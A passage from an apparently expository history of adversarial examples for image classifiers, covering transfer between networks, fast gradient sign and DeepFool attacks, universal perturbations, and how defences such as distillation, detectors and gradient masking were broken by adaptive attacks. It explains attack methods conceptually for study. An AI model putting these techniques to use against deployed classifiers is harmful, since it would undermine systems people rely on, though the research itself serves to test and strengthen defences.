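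In the same experiment, the linear model with the strong penalty misclassified 21.1% of the images altered for the 100-unit network, but this is not evidence of transfer because it also misclassified 21.2% of the ordinary training images. Images altered for that linear model fooled the other models between 34.4% and 76.2% of the time. These images had the largest distortion, 0.14, but the size of the distortion alone does not explain their success, since random noise of 0.3 made the two neural networks wrong on at most 5% of images.

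All six models had learned from the same 60,000 digits, so the shared errors might still have come from peculiarities of those particular images. To find out, Szegedy and colleagues split the digits into two halves of 30,000 and trained three new networks. Networks A and B learned from one half, and network C from the other. A and C had the same design, with two hidden layers of 100 units, while B had layers of 123 and 456 units. This time they altered test images, which none of the networks had seen. On unaltered test images, each network had an error of about 2%. The table gives each network's error on the altered ones:

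| Test images | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered to fool A | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Altered to fool B | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Altered to fool C | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Random noise of 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Altered to fool A, amplified to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Altered to fool B, amplified to 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Altered to fool C, amplified to 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
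| Random noise of 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

C misclassified 5.9% of the images altered to fool A. This was more than twice its error rate on images with noise, but only about four percentage points above its ordinary error rate. If the experiment had stopped there, transfer between separately trained networks would have looked like a minor effect.

Szegedy and colleagues then enlarged each change without altering its direction, raising the average distortion from about 0.06 to 0.1. (The paper calls this a 40% increase, but it is about two thirds.) C's error rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of the same size. This is probably because the original search stops as soon as A gives the wrong answer, so its images lie only just past A's boundary. If C's boundary is slightly further away in the same direction, an image can fool A but not C. This fits Biggio and Roli's complaint that the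 smallest successful change is a poor guide to what a determined attacker can do.

The amplified figures also show how much the training images matter. A and B had different designs but learned from the same half of the images, and altered images made to fool one also fooled the other at least 96% of the time. A and C had the same design but no training images in common, and the rates were 43% and 27%. Since random noise had almost no effect, A and C must still have learned something in common that made them vulnerable to some of the same alterations. Both halves came from the same collection of digits, so the obvious candidate is some regularity in the whole collection. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that the blind spots were connected to the data distribution "in a non-obvious way" but did not explain the connection.

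This form of transfer was more worrying than the one Biggio and colleagues had found. Their attacker trained a substitute on the target's outputs, whereas network A was trained without any outputs from C. Someone could apparently attack a network without ever querying it, by training another network on similar data.

However, the paper did not show this for convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image and were the best vision systems by 2013. It reports no convolutional results on digits. For AlexNet, a convolutional network, it gives example images and an average distortion, but no transfer rates and no comparison with noise. Szegedy and colleagues wrote only that their first experiments with AlexNet gave them reason to believe that convolutional networks might behave similarly.

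### How far a network can magnify a change

If a tiny change to the input overturns the answer, the network must be magnifying it somewhere. Szegedy and colleagues tried to measure how much each layer could contribute. Write φₖ for the calculation done by layer k. The layer's Lipschitz constant Lₖ is the smallest number for which

‖φₖ(x) − φₖ(x + r)‖ ≤ Lₖ‖r‖

holds for every input x and every change r. A layer with a constant of 3 can make a change up to three times as long, but never more. In AlexNet, a typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants, and replaces negative results with zero. Adding constants does not affect the distance between two inputs, and replacing negative numbers with zero can only bring them closer together. The layer's constant is therefore at most the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector, a number known as its largest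 singular value.

The layers work one after another, so the network's constant L is at most the product of the layers' constants. For AlexNet's five convolutional layers, the upper bounds were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11, and for its three remaining layers of weights they were 3.12, 4 and 4. The product of these bounds is about 790,000, not counting the layers that rescale values.

A small value of L would guarantee safety. Suppose that the correct label's score is higher than every other score by at least m. Two scores can approach each other by at most √2 × L‖r‖, so no change shorter than

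m / (√2 L)

can alter the answer. With m = 10 and L = 1, the network would be safe against any change shorter than about 7. With L = 790,000, the guarantee covers only changes shorter than about 0.000009. Researchers now call a guarantee that no change within a stated budget can alter the answer certified robustness.

A large bound, by contrast, does not prove that a network is unstable, because it assumes that every layer stretches the same change by its maximum amount. In a two-layer network, for example, the first layer might double one number and halve another, and the second layer might do the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the bound for the network is 4, but the layers undo each other and the network magnifies nothing. AlexNet's true constant could likewise be far below 790,000. Szegedy and colleagues stated that large bounds do not imply adversarial examples, and they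 proposed penalising the bounds during training.

Shalizi found the analysis "not very persuasive" for another reason. A Lipschitz constant covers every possible input, including the meaningless static that makes up almost all possible images. A network could magnify changes enormously there and hardly at all near real photographs. The adversarial examples are better evidence of how a network behaves near photographs. The layer bounds also do not explain why a change made for one network should work on another.

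### Errors like the rational numbers

In the paper's final discussion, Szegedy and colleagues asked how a network that generalises well can fail on images that look just like the ones it gets right. They guessed that adversarial examples are so improbable that they almost never appear in a test set, yet are "dense (much like the rational numbers)", and so lie near virtually every test image.

The rational numbers are the fractions, such as 1/2. They are dense in the number line, meaning that every interval contains some, but they take up no length, so a number drawn at random from an interval has probability zero of being rational. Tanay and Griffin turned the comparison into a classifier that is supposed to tell positive numbers from negative ones. It is right for every irrational number and wrong for every rational one. It would score 100% on randomly drawn numbers, yet there are errors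 arbitrarily close to every number it classifies. When Shalizi's reading group discussed the idea, one member pointed out that always being wrong on a set like the rationals would leave a classifier's average error unchanged. Shalizi agreed, but suggested it would be hard to prove that adversarial images of dogs form a set of this kind.

Taken literally, the guess that adversarial examples form a dense set is false for these networks. A network's scores are continuous, so a small enough change to the image changes them by an arbitrarily small amount. If the correct label leads by some margin, it keeps the lead for every image within some distance, and a dense set of errors would leave no such error-free region. Gal and Smith (2018) note in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* that continuity alone is enough to refute the literal guess. The Lipschitz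 analysis in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, the paper that made the guess, already refutes it, because the distance it guarantees for AlexNet is extremely small but not zero. That paper's abstract describes what networks learn as "fairly discontinuous", but "very steep" would have been more accurate.

Continuity also rules out isolated errors. If a wrong label scores highest by some margin on an altered image, it also scores highest on all sufficiently similar images, so each such adversarial example lies in a region of others. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) reports that later experiments undermined the original account by finding such regions. Gal and Smith credit Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) with refuting it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*.

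This argument does not rule out a weaker version of the guess, in which errors could fill small regions that take up very little of the space but lie close to nearly every test image. The classifier with 1,000 narrow strips in the first section has errors of this kind. The experiments fit the weaker version reasonably well, since the search found an error near every image it was tried on and random noise of the same size almost never produced one. But they do not show how probable such errors are among natural images, and Szegedy and colleagues admitted that they had no deep understanding of how often adversarial examples appear. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* rejects the idea that adversarial examples lie in regions of especially low probability, but largely because it assumes that there is nothing special about where they lie.

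Tanay and Griffin raise the more basic question of why training would produce a classifier with tiny pockets of error near every image, even if such a classifier is possible. According to them, Szegedy and colleagues suggested only that the strong non-linearity of deep networks made the pockets possible. Non-linearity cannot be the whole explanation, because three of the six digit models in the Szegedy paper were linear, and the search found adversarial examples for all three. In a linear classifier, if two images receive the same label, so does every image on the straight line between them. Each label therefore occupies a single unbroken region that cannot contain pockets of another label.

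## First explanations and why ordinary tests had missed the failure, 2014 to 2016

Linear classifiers have adversarial examples even though they cannot contain pockets of error. A year after the discovery, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took this as a clue and argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that deep networks fail because they are too linear. Few people expected this, because researchers at the time commonly thought of deep networks as highly non-linear, according to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018).

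### How small changes add up

A linear classifier for two labels computes a score from its n inputs,

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

and chooses a label according to whether the score is above some threshold. Suppose an attacker wants to raise the score and may change each input by at most ε. He should raise every input with a positive weight by ε and lower every input with a negative weight by ε. This change is ε·sign(w), where sign(w) lists +1 for each positive weight and −1 for each negative one. Input i then adds ε|wᵢ| to the score, so the whole change adds

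ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn,

where m is the average size of a weight. The L-infinity norm of the change is ε however many inputs there are, but its effect on the score grows with n. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has n = 150,528 inputs. If m = 0.01 and ε = 0.007, each input contributes only 0.00007, yet together they shift the score by about 10.5.

Designers of neural networks prefer units that behave almost linearly, because they are easier to train. AlexNet's units, for example, pass positive sums on unchanged. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that an attack on a linear model should therefore damage a network too, with the gradient in place of the weights:

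r = ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x).

In the fast gradient sign method, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. The L-BFGS search of 2013 needed many such gradient calculations for each image.

Their best-known example is a photograph of a panda, which they altered to fool GoogLeNet, a more accurate ImageNet network than AlexNet. They used ε = 0.007, the equivalent of one grey level in an ordinary image file. Goodfellow, in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, a later article, reports that the network labelled the original a panda with 60% confidence and the altered copy a gibbon with 99% confidence. (Confidence is the probability that a network attaches to its answer.)

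The method also worked on whole test sets. On digits, with ε = 0.25, it made a linear softmax classifier wrong on 99.9% of the images. A maxout network, whose units output the largest of several weighted sums, got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, ε = 0.1 made a convolutional network wrong on 87.15% of the images. The method altered the digits far more than the panda, by up to about 64 grey levels per pixel, and anyone can see the change. Goodfellow and colleagues defend using such a large change by noting that a digit's pixels are essentially ink or no ink, so people can still read the altered digits easily.

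Because logistic regression is linear, the method finds the most damaging change that the budget allows. A logistic regression model that told 3s from 7s had a test error of 1.6%, which rose to 99% under attack at ε = 0.25. The 99% is therefore the worst-case error on those images, not just a lower bound on it.

### Why random noise had found nothing

The same algebra shows why tests with random noise had reassured people. On photographs, as on the digits of 2013, random noise hardly moves an image in the harmful direction. If every weight has the same size m and a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down by ε, most of the contributions to the score cancel. The change in the score then has a standard deviation of εm√n, while the chosen signs change it by εmn. For the photograph above, random signs typically shift the score by about 0.027 and chosen signs shift it by 10.5, a difference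 of a factor of √n, or 388.

Stronger random noise could not have matched the effect of the adversarial change. If ε is one grey level, random signs would have to move every pixel by 388 levels to have the same typical effect, but the full range from black to white is only 255 levels.

Whether a shift of 10.5 changes the label depends on how far the correct label was ahead, which the algebra does not say.

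### What held-out tests left out

Standard evaluation draws test images at random and never searches for images the model gets wrong, so it can miss severe failures. The logistic regression model misclassified 1.6% of the original digits but 99% of the same digits after adversarial perturbation.

Training on altered copies of images had not solved the problem, because researchers chose alterations they expected in the test set, such as shifts. Goodfellow and colleagues tried adding noise to the training images of a maxout network, with ε again at 0.25. Without noise, the network got 89.4% of the adversarial digits wrong. The error was 86.2% when the noise moved each pixel up or down by exactly ε, and 90.4% when it moved each pixel by a random amount up to ε. Noise mostly cancels out along the harmful direction, so the noisy images seldom taught the network anything about that direction.

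Benchmarks also score networks on average error, so competing for the best score gives researchers no reason to improve the worst case. The best evidence for this came from *DeepFool*, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), who wanted an accurate way to measure the smallest change to an image that alters a network's label. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the image, which makes the distance to the nearest boundary easy to calculate. It moves the image to this estimated boundary, recomputes the gradient, and repeats until the label changes.

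The table gives the average change each method needed, as a percentage of the image's L2 norm. For the fast gradient sign method, the researchers used the smallest ε that made the classifier misclassify 90% of the images.

| Network | Images | Test error | Change needed, DeepFool | Change needed, fast gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Digits | 1% | 20% | 100% |
| Fully connected | Digits | 1.7% | 11% | 39% |
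| Network in Network | CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 2.3% | 12% |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 3.0% | 13% |
| CaffeNet | ImageNet | 42.6% | 0.27% | 3.5% |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 31.3% | 0.19% | 4.7% |

GoogLeNet made far fewer test errors than CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet, yet DeepFool fooled it with a smaller change. The two CIFAR-10 networks show the same pattern. On digits, though, the more accurate network was also harder to fool. (The paper's text says that a change 1,000 times smaller than the image is enough for the ImageNet networks. The averages in its table are closer to 1/370 and 1/530.)

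A network's measured robustness also depended on the attack. GoogLeNet looks more robust than CaffeNet under the fast gradient sign method, but less robust under DeepFool. The fast method also overestimated the robustness of every network in the table, because it needed larger changes than DeepFool to fool them. Part of that gap comes from the norm used to measure the changes, since the fast method is designed for small L-infinity changes. But even by that norm, the changes it needed to fool the four smaller networks were about two to three times as large as DeepFool's.

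### One change for most images

In the linear account, the direction of a change matters more than the image it starts from. If so, a single change should work on many images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for one that would fool an ImageNet network on most photographs. They started with an empty change v and went through 10,000 training images:

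1. Add v to the next image. If the network's label changes, go on to another image.
2. Otherwise, use DeepFool to find the smallest further change that alters the label, and add it to v.
3. If v is now over the budget, bring it back to the edge.
4. Keep going through the images until v alters enough labels.

They then added v to 50,000 photographs they had not used to make it. It changed no pixel value by more than 10 levels, but altered between 77.8% and 93.7% of the labels the networks assigned, depending on which of six networks they attacked. These figures are not error rates, because some of the original labels were already wrong. A change made from only 500 images, fewer than one per category, still altered more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels.

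On CaffeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared universal and random changes of the same L2 norm, about 4% of an average photograph's. The universal change altered 85% of the labels, and random ones altered 10%. This confirms on real photographs what the algebra suggests, that searching can find failures that random sampling mostly misses. It also shows that the failures are systematic. The researchers found that most of the shortest routes to a boundary lie within a small set of directions, and a random change confined to 100 of these directions altered 38% of the labels. If the boundaries near different photographs faced in unrelated directions, even the best universal change would do little better than noise.

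The changes also transferred between networks. One made for VGG-19 altered more than half of the labels assigned by each of the other five networks, providing the evidence on convolutional networks and photographs that the 2013 paper had lacked. To explain transfer, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained for the same task all come to resemble the same linear classifier. They tested this by showing a linear softmax model the digits that had fooled their maxout network. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function (RBF) network, which is confident only about images close to a stored template, agreed with the maxout network 54.3% of the time. The explanation fits many of the shared mistakes, but Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that it does not fit all of them.

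### Fooling images and the rereading of high scores

An adversarial example still shows the original object, but *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) presented images that show no recognisable object and that networks still label with near certainty. An evolutionary algorithm made these images by keeping the highest-scoring image so far for each label. It repeatedly copied one of these images, altered the copy at random, and ran it through the network. If the copy scored higher than the current best for any label, it replaced that image. One version of the algorithm altered single pixels, and another altered a small program that draws regular patterns.

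A digit network labelled the resulting static with 99.99% confidence within 50 generations. A copy of AlexNet was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence across the 1,000 ImageNet labels was 21.59%, although its confidence was at least 99% for 45 of them. For patterned images, the median was 88.11%, about the same as for natural photographs.

The patterns often contained a fragment of the object, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball". Many patterns repeated a fragment, and deleting some of the copies tended to lower the network's confidence slightly. Nguyen and colleagues inferred that networks learn such parts rather than an object's overall structure, and wrote that their results raised questions about the "true generalization capabilities" of deep networks.

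Fooling a digit classifier did not require evolved images. When Goodfellow and colleagues gave their maxout network 10,000 images of random noise, it assigned more than 50% probability to some digit for 98.35% of them. Such errors are easy to find by chance, unlike adversarial examples. Held-out tests missed them for a different reason, because every test image belongs to one of the classes the network is trained to recognize.

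Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that models with excellent test scores had built "a Potemkin village that works well" on natural data but turns out to be fake elsewhere. In their view, correctly labeling test data does not imply that models "truly understand the tasks" people give them. Researchers still accepted the scores but no longer inferred from them that a network had learned what the objects are. The Potemkin comparison goes a little too far, since a network that labels new photographs correctly must be using something in them that correlates with the label. A later account, which *Discussion and Author Responses* defends, starts from that point.

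### Whether deep learning was specially at fault

Much of the press coverage treated the failures as a flaw of deep learning. Bi (2014) warned in *Does Deep Learning Have Deep Flaws?*, an article on the data-science website KDnuggets, that adversarial examples may be rare but "'rare' does not mean never", and imagined such blind spots in banking and criminal detection. Zachary Lipton, a PhD student, replied in KDnuggets' *(Deep Learning’s Deep Flaws)’s Deep Flaws* that nearly every machine learning method has the same weakness. He pointed out that an attacker can fool a logistic regression model with thousands of features by pushing one feature to an extreme value, or by slightly shifting one that has a large weight. He thought the findings shocked only people who had expected deep networks to think like humans. He also doubted that many real attackers would have the access to a model that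 such attacks require.

Yoshua Bengio and Goodfellow joined the discussion in the comments, and the site's editor asked Goodfellow to expand his contribution into an article. Goodfellow agreed with Lipton that deep learning was not uniquely at fault, because he and his colleagues had produced adversarial examples for every model they had tested, including nearest neighbour. He disagreed that attackers need access to the target model, since they can prepare examples on their own model that also fool the target. According to the 2014 paper, deep networks even have an advantage over linear models, because a network with enough hidden units can in principle give a constant answer around each training image and different answers around different images. This does not guarantee that training will find such a network.

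The evidence shows that simpler models are vulnerable too, but not that they are equally vulnerable, so it supports a slightly weaker claim than Goodfellow's. The linear classifiers failed when each pixel could change by up to 64 grey levels, whereas GoogLeNet mistook a panda for a gibbon after a change of one grey level per pixel.

### Objections to the linear account

Tanay and Griffin made this difference part of a wider case against the linear explanation. They accepted that a chosen change shifts the score by εmn, but pointed out that the score also grows in proportion to n if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, so the size of the shift relative to the score does not depend on n. To check this, they enlarged the digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear support vector machine on each size. Both had a test error of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of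 the test digits took changes with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

This is a good objection to the claim that high dimension causes the failure, but it doesn't affect the comparison with noise. As n grows, the effect of a chosen change stays the same relative to the score, while the effect of random noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The algebra is therefore a better explanation of why noise checks missed the failure than of why the failure exists.

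Tanay and Griffin also built a linear classifier that has no adversarial examples, which indicates that being linear is not enough to make a classifier fragile. In their artificial images, the left half is random noise and the right half is either all black or all white. The trained classifier ignored the left half and gave every pixel on the right about the same weight. An attacker has to turn the whole right half grey to reach the classifier's decision boundary, and a person would then be undecided too.

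Their own explanation, boundary tilting, starts from the fact that real images vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. Suppose each input has two numbers. The first is +1 for one label and −1 for the other, and the second always stays between −0.001 and 0.001. A classifier that uses only the sign of the first number is always right, and an attacker has to move an input by 1 to fool it. Now take a classifier that uses the sign of

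(first number) + 100 × (second number).

This classifier is also always right on real data, because the extra term there is never larger than 0.1. But an attacker can fool it by changing the second number by about 0.01. The boundary is tilted so far that it almost touches the data, and no held-out test can reveal the tilt because no test input varies that much in the second number.

Tanay and Griffin worked out the mathematics only for linear classifiers, where they could make the fragility as large as they liked without losing accuracy. It remained a conjecture that the boundaries of deep networks tilt in the same way. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) added the conjecture that training on adversarial examples removes the tilt.

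Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, later tested the linear account's main assumption directly on deep networks. A network with units like AlexNet's is made up of exactly linear pieces, and their method finds every bend along a straight line between two inputs. They found more bends in the direction of an attack than in random directions, and rejected the assumption. Networks given a form of robust training were also much more linear than ordinary ones, the opposite of what one would expect if too much linearity caused the problem. The bends may still be slight, since DeepFool, which treats a network as linear at every step, usually needed fewer than three steps to change the label.

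## Defences that passed their own tests, 2014 to 2026

The papers of 2013 and 2014 that described adversarial examples also suggested adding them to the training data as a defence. Many other defences followed, and researchers usually judged each one by how well it withstood the attacks available at the time. They assumed that a network that withstood known attacks would withstand every attack within the budget, which repeated the earlier mistake of assuming that a network with high accuracy on ordinary images would also be right about images that looked the same.

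### Training on adversarial examples

Szegedy and colleagues trained a small network on images of digits mixed with a pool of adversarial examples, continually replacing some of the pool with new ones. They hoped mainly for better accuracy on ordinary images, and test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size trained with only a penalty on large weights. But the L-BFGS search they used to find adversarial examples was too slow for larger experiments.

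The fast gradient sign method made adversarial examples cheap enough to produce afresh at every training step. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network to reduce

½ loss(x) + ½ loss(x + ε · sign(gradient)),

which gives equal weight to each original digit and to a copy altered to fool the network in its current state. This is adversarial training. On digits altered by the fast method with ε = 0.25, the network's error fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When an altered digit still fooled it, its average confidence in the wrong answer was 81.4%.

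The 17.9% is the error under one fairly weak attack, which takes a single gradient step. An iterative attack, like the one Biggio and colleagues used on PDF detectors, takes many small steps and stays within the budget. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) compared the two kinds of attack on undefended networks, with a randomly chosen wrong label as the target. The single-step attack succeeded on 42% of digits, 51% of CIFAR-10 images and 2% of ImageNet photographs, and the iterative attack on 100%, 100% and 99%. Networks trained only against the single-step attack often remained vulnerable to attacks that took several steps. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) lists this kind of training among the methods with important known shortcomings.

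### Defensive distillation

A defence from 2015 appeared to stop almost every attack. It changes the last step of a network, which converts the labels' scores, called logits, into probabilities with the softmax function:

probability of label i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Here zᵢ is the logit of label i, and T is a number called the temperature, which is normally 1. Raising it makes the probabilities more equal. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed the following procedure:

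1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run the training images through it and record the probabilities it gives.
3. Train a second network of the same design at the same temperature, with those probabilities as its labels.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

The recorded probabilities contain more information than the original labels. A 7 that looks a little like a 1 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1". Papernot and colleagues expected a network trained on such labels to be less overconfident and to change its answers more smoothly. They tested distillation against their own attack, which alters a small number of pixels. Distillation cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. The gradients the attack relied on shrank by a factor of up to 10³⁰, which they took as a sign that the network had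 become less sensitive to its input.

In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence also withstood the fast gradient sign method. The same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed that a slightly modified standard attack broke it. The attack made distilled networks give a chosen wrong label for 96.4% of digits by changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

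### How a defence can hide the gradient

Distillation had stopped the earlier attacks because of rounding. Training the second network at a temperature of 100 makes its logits about 100 times larger, and they stay large when the temperature returns to 1.

If a network with two labels gives the correct label a logit 5 higher than the other's, the wrong label has a probability of 1/(1 + e⁵), or about 0.7%, and an attacker can compute how this probability responds to each pixel. Multiplying both logits by 100 widens the gap to 500 and reduces the probability to about 10⁻²¹⁷. A computer that uses 32-bit numbers, which cannot represent positive values much below 10⁻⁴⁵, rounds both this probability and its gradient to zero, so an attack that follows the gradient has no direction to go in. But the network outputs the label with the higher logit, and the multiplication doesn't change which one is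 higher, so any altered image that fooled the first network also fools the second.

An attacker can undo the effect by dividing the logits by 100 before computing the gradient. This made the L-BFGS search work again, but the fast gradient sign method still failed, and Carlini and Wagner wrote that they could not explain why.

In their longer paper of August 2016, Carlini and Wagner avoided using the network's output probabilities. Their attacks compare the target label's logit with the highest of the other logits and change the image until the target's logit is the highest. The attacks fooled the distilled networks on every image. Distillation made the attacker's task a little harder, since the average L2 change needed to reach a random target rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on digits and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner call this "almost no value", which is a little harsh given the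 CIFAR-10 result, but the protection was far from the near-immunity that the first tests had suggested.

Researchers call this gradient masking. The defence deprives attackers of a useful gradient but leaves the adversarial examples in place. Biggio and colleagues had met the same problem in 2013, when their attack on neural networks that detected malicious PDF files stalled because the gradient was almost zero. The design of those networks had masked the gradient unintentionally, as distillation did.

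### Ten detectors

Because classifying adversarial examples correctly had proved hard, some researchers tried to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detectors from the first seven papers on the subject. They attacked each detector under up to three assumptions: that the attacker did not know it existed, knew how its designers had trained it, or knew everything about it.

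Six of the ten defences were much less effective than their designers believed, even against an attacker who did not know about them. Against an attacker who knew everything about them, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images such as digits.

One of the detectors, by Kathrin Grosse and colleagues, shows why a good detection rate proved little. They added an eleventh label, "adversarial", to a digit network and trained it on altered digits. When Carlini and Wagner altered new digits to fool the original, undefended network, the detector caught 98.5% of them. They then ran the same attack directly on the network with eleven labels, and it succeeded every time, with the average L2 change rising only from 2.05 to 2.26. The detector had learned to recognise changes made to fool another network, and the attackers searched for changes it did not recognise.

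Combining several weak defences did not help much either. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) attacked combinations of detectors and other methods, including some whose parts seemed to complement each other. They found that the combinations were not significantly harder to defeat than the individual parts.

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the particular defence. A test that omits adaptive attacks measures how a defence performs against people who are not trying to defeat it, so its results are not good evidence of security.

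### Nine defences from one conference

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined the nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR that claimed to withstand white-box attacks but offered no proof. One was a detection method that its designers said they had not intended as a defence. Seven of the nine relied on some form of gradient masking, and the researchers defeated six of these completely and one partially.

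They found three ways in which these defences spoiled the gradient, and a way around each:

- Some added a step with no usable gradient. Thermometer encoding, for instance, replaces a pixel value of 0.66 with the digits 1111110000. Attackers can run the defence as usual but compute the gradient as if that step were a similar, smooth function.
- Others altered the image or the network at random, so that the gradient from one run is misleading for the next. Attackers can average the gradient over many runs.
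- Others processed the image through a very long chain of calculations, along which the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. Attackers can replace the chain with a shortcut when they compute the gradient.

The table compares the accuracy under attack in the original papers with the accuracy under the new attacks.

| Defence | Images | Original test | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
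| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend, which moves an image towards more probable ones | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Rebuilding the image, for example from patches of clean images | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |

The paper that proposed random resizing discussed a stronger attack that covered more of the random choices, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Averaging the gradient over a sample of the choices was enough to break the defence.

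Athalye and colleagues also listed signs of masking that readers can check for in published results. Without masking, an iterative attack should do at least as well as a single-step one. An attack that can change the image without limit should always succeed, because it could replace the image entirely. A white-box attacker, who knows the network, should do at least as well as one who does not. Thermometer encoding failed this last check in its designers' own tests, where its accuracy was 80% against their white-box attack but 67% against images made to fool a different network.

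The 2014 results for adversarial training show a faint version of the same sign. An attacker should do at least as well using the target network's own gradient as using a different network. But digits altered for the original network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, slightly more often than the 17.9% for digits altered using the adversarially trained network's own gradient.

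### Training against the strongest attack available

Of the two ICLR defences that did not mask gradients, the more influential was that of Mądry and colleagues. They wrote the goal of adversarial training as a single problem with two parts:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over r, with every pixel change at most ε, of loss(x + r, y) ].

In the inner part, the attacker looks for the permitted change r to each image x, with label y, that makes the loss as large as possible. The defender adjusts the network's weights θ in the outer part to make that largest loss small. Goodfellow and colleagues' method fits the same scheme and approximates the inner part with a single gradient step.

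Mądry and colleagues used a stronger attack, projected gradient descent, which starts from a random point within the allowed range of changes and moves step by step until the loss stops rising. The search could get stuck on a minor peak in the loss and miss a much higher one. To check for this, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points but reached nearly equal losses, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no gradient-based attack would find changes that raised the loss much further.

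Madry and colleagues' best digit network classified more than 89% of images correctly under the strongest attacks they tried, and their CIFAR-10 network 46%. They published the code and invited others to attack the networks. Athalye and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 network, changing each pixel by at most about 8 grey levels, and measured 47% accuracy. They found no signs of gradient masking. They also could not lower the accuracy claimed for one other defence, a variant of adversarial training, but its claims were much weaker.

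Mądry and colleagues sometimes describe their formula as a guarantee. It would be one if anyone could solve the inner maximisation exactly, because a small maximum would mean that no permitted change does harm. Projected gradient descent finds a high point but cannot show that there is no higher one. The evidence for these networks is therefore that many capable people attacked them and failed to do much better than projected gradient descent, which is considerably more evidence than the other defences had. Athalye and colleagues note, however, that training against small L-infinity changes gives only limited protection against changes measured in other ways, and that researchers had found adversarial training difficult on a dataset the size of ImageNet.

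### Thirteen defences that had faced adaptive attacks

Researchers took the criticism seriously. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen recent defences from leading conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) and reduced the accuracy of all thirteen substantially below the original claims. They chose the defences to represent different ideas, so the result is not a failure rate for the whole field, but they reported every defence they chose, including those that turned out to fail for similar reasons.

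One of the thirteen defences, k-winners-take-all, hides gradients on purpose. In each layer, it keeps the k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs are kept, so the network's scores change abruptly and the gradient at any point describes only a tiny area around it. The designers reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they combined this with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues recovered the overall slope by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone would have done far better, because the masking had also weakened the attack used in training, so the network learned from examples that were too easy.

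Another defence, "The Odds are Odd", adds random noise to an image and rejects it if the logits shift too much in a suspicious direction. This makes standard attacks easy to catch. Some stop just past the decision boundary, where noise returns the image to its original class, and others push the network to an unnaturally high confidence. Tramèr and colleagues took an ordinary image of another class and altered their input until its logits matched that image's. The defence had a claimed detection rate of 71.4%, but it caught 17% of these altered inputs, and none once the attack also took the noise into account.

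These attacks needed no new techniques. Tramèr and colleagues found that the designers had often tested their defences with an attack that had broken an earlier one, without adapting it. No single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". The designers of twelve defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the designers of the other did not reply.

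### Measuring robust accuracy with a standard attack

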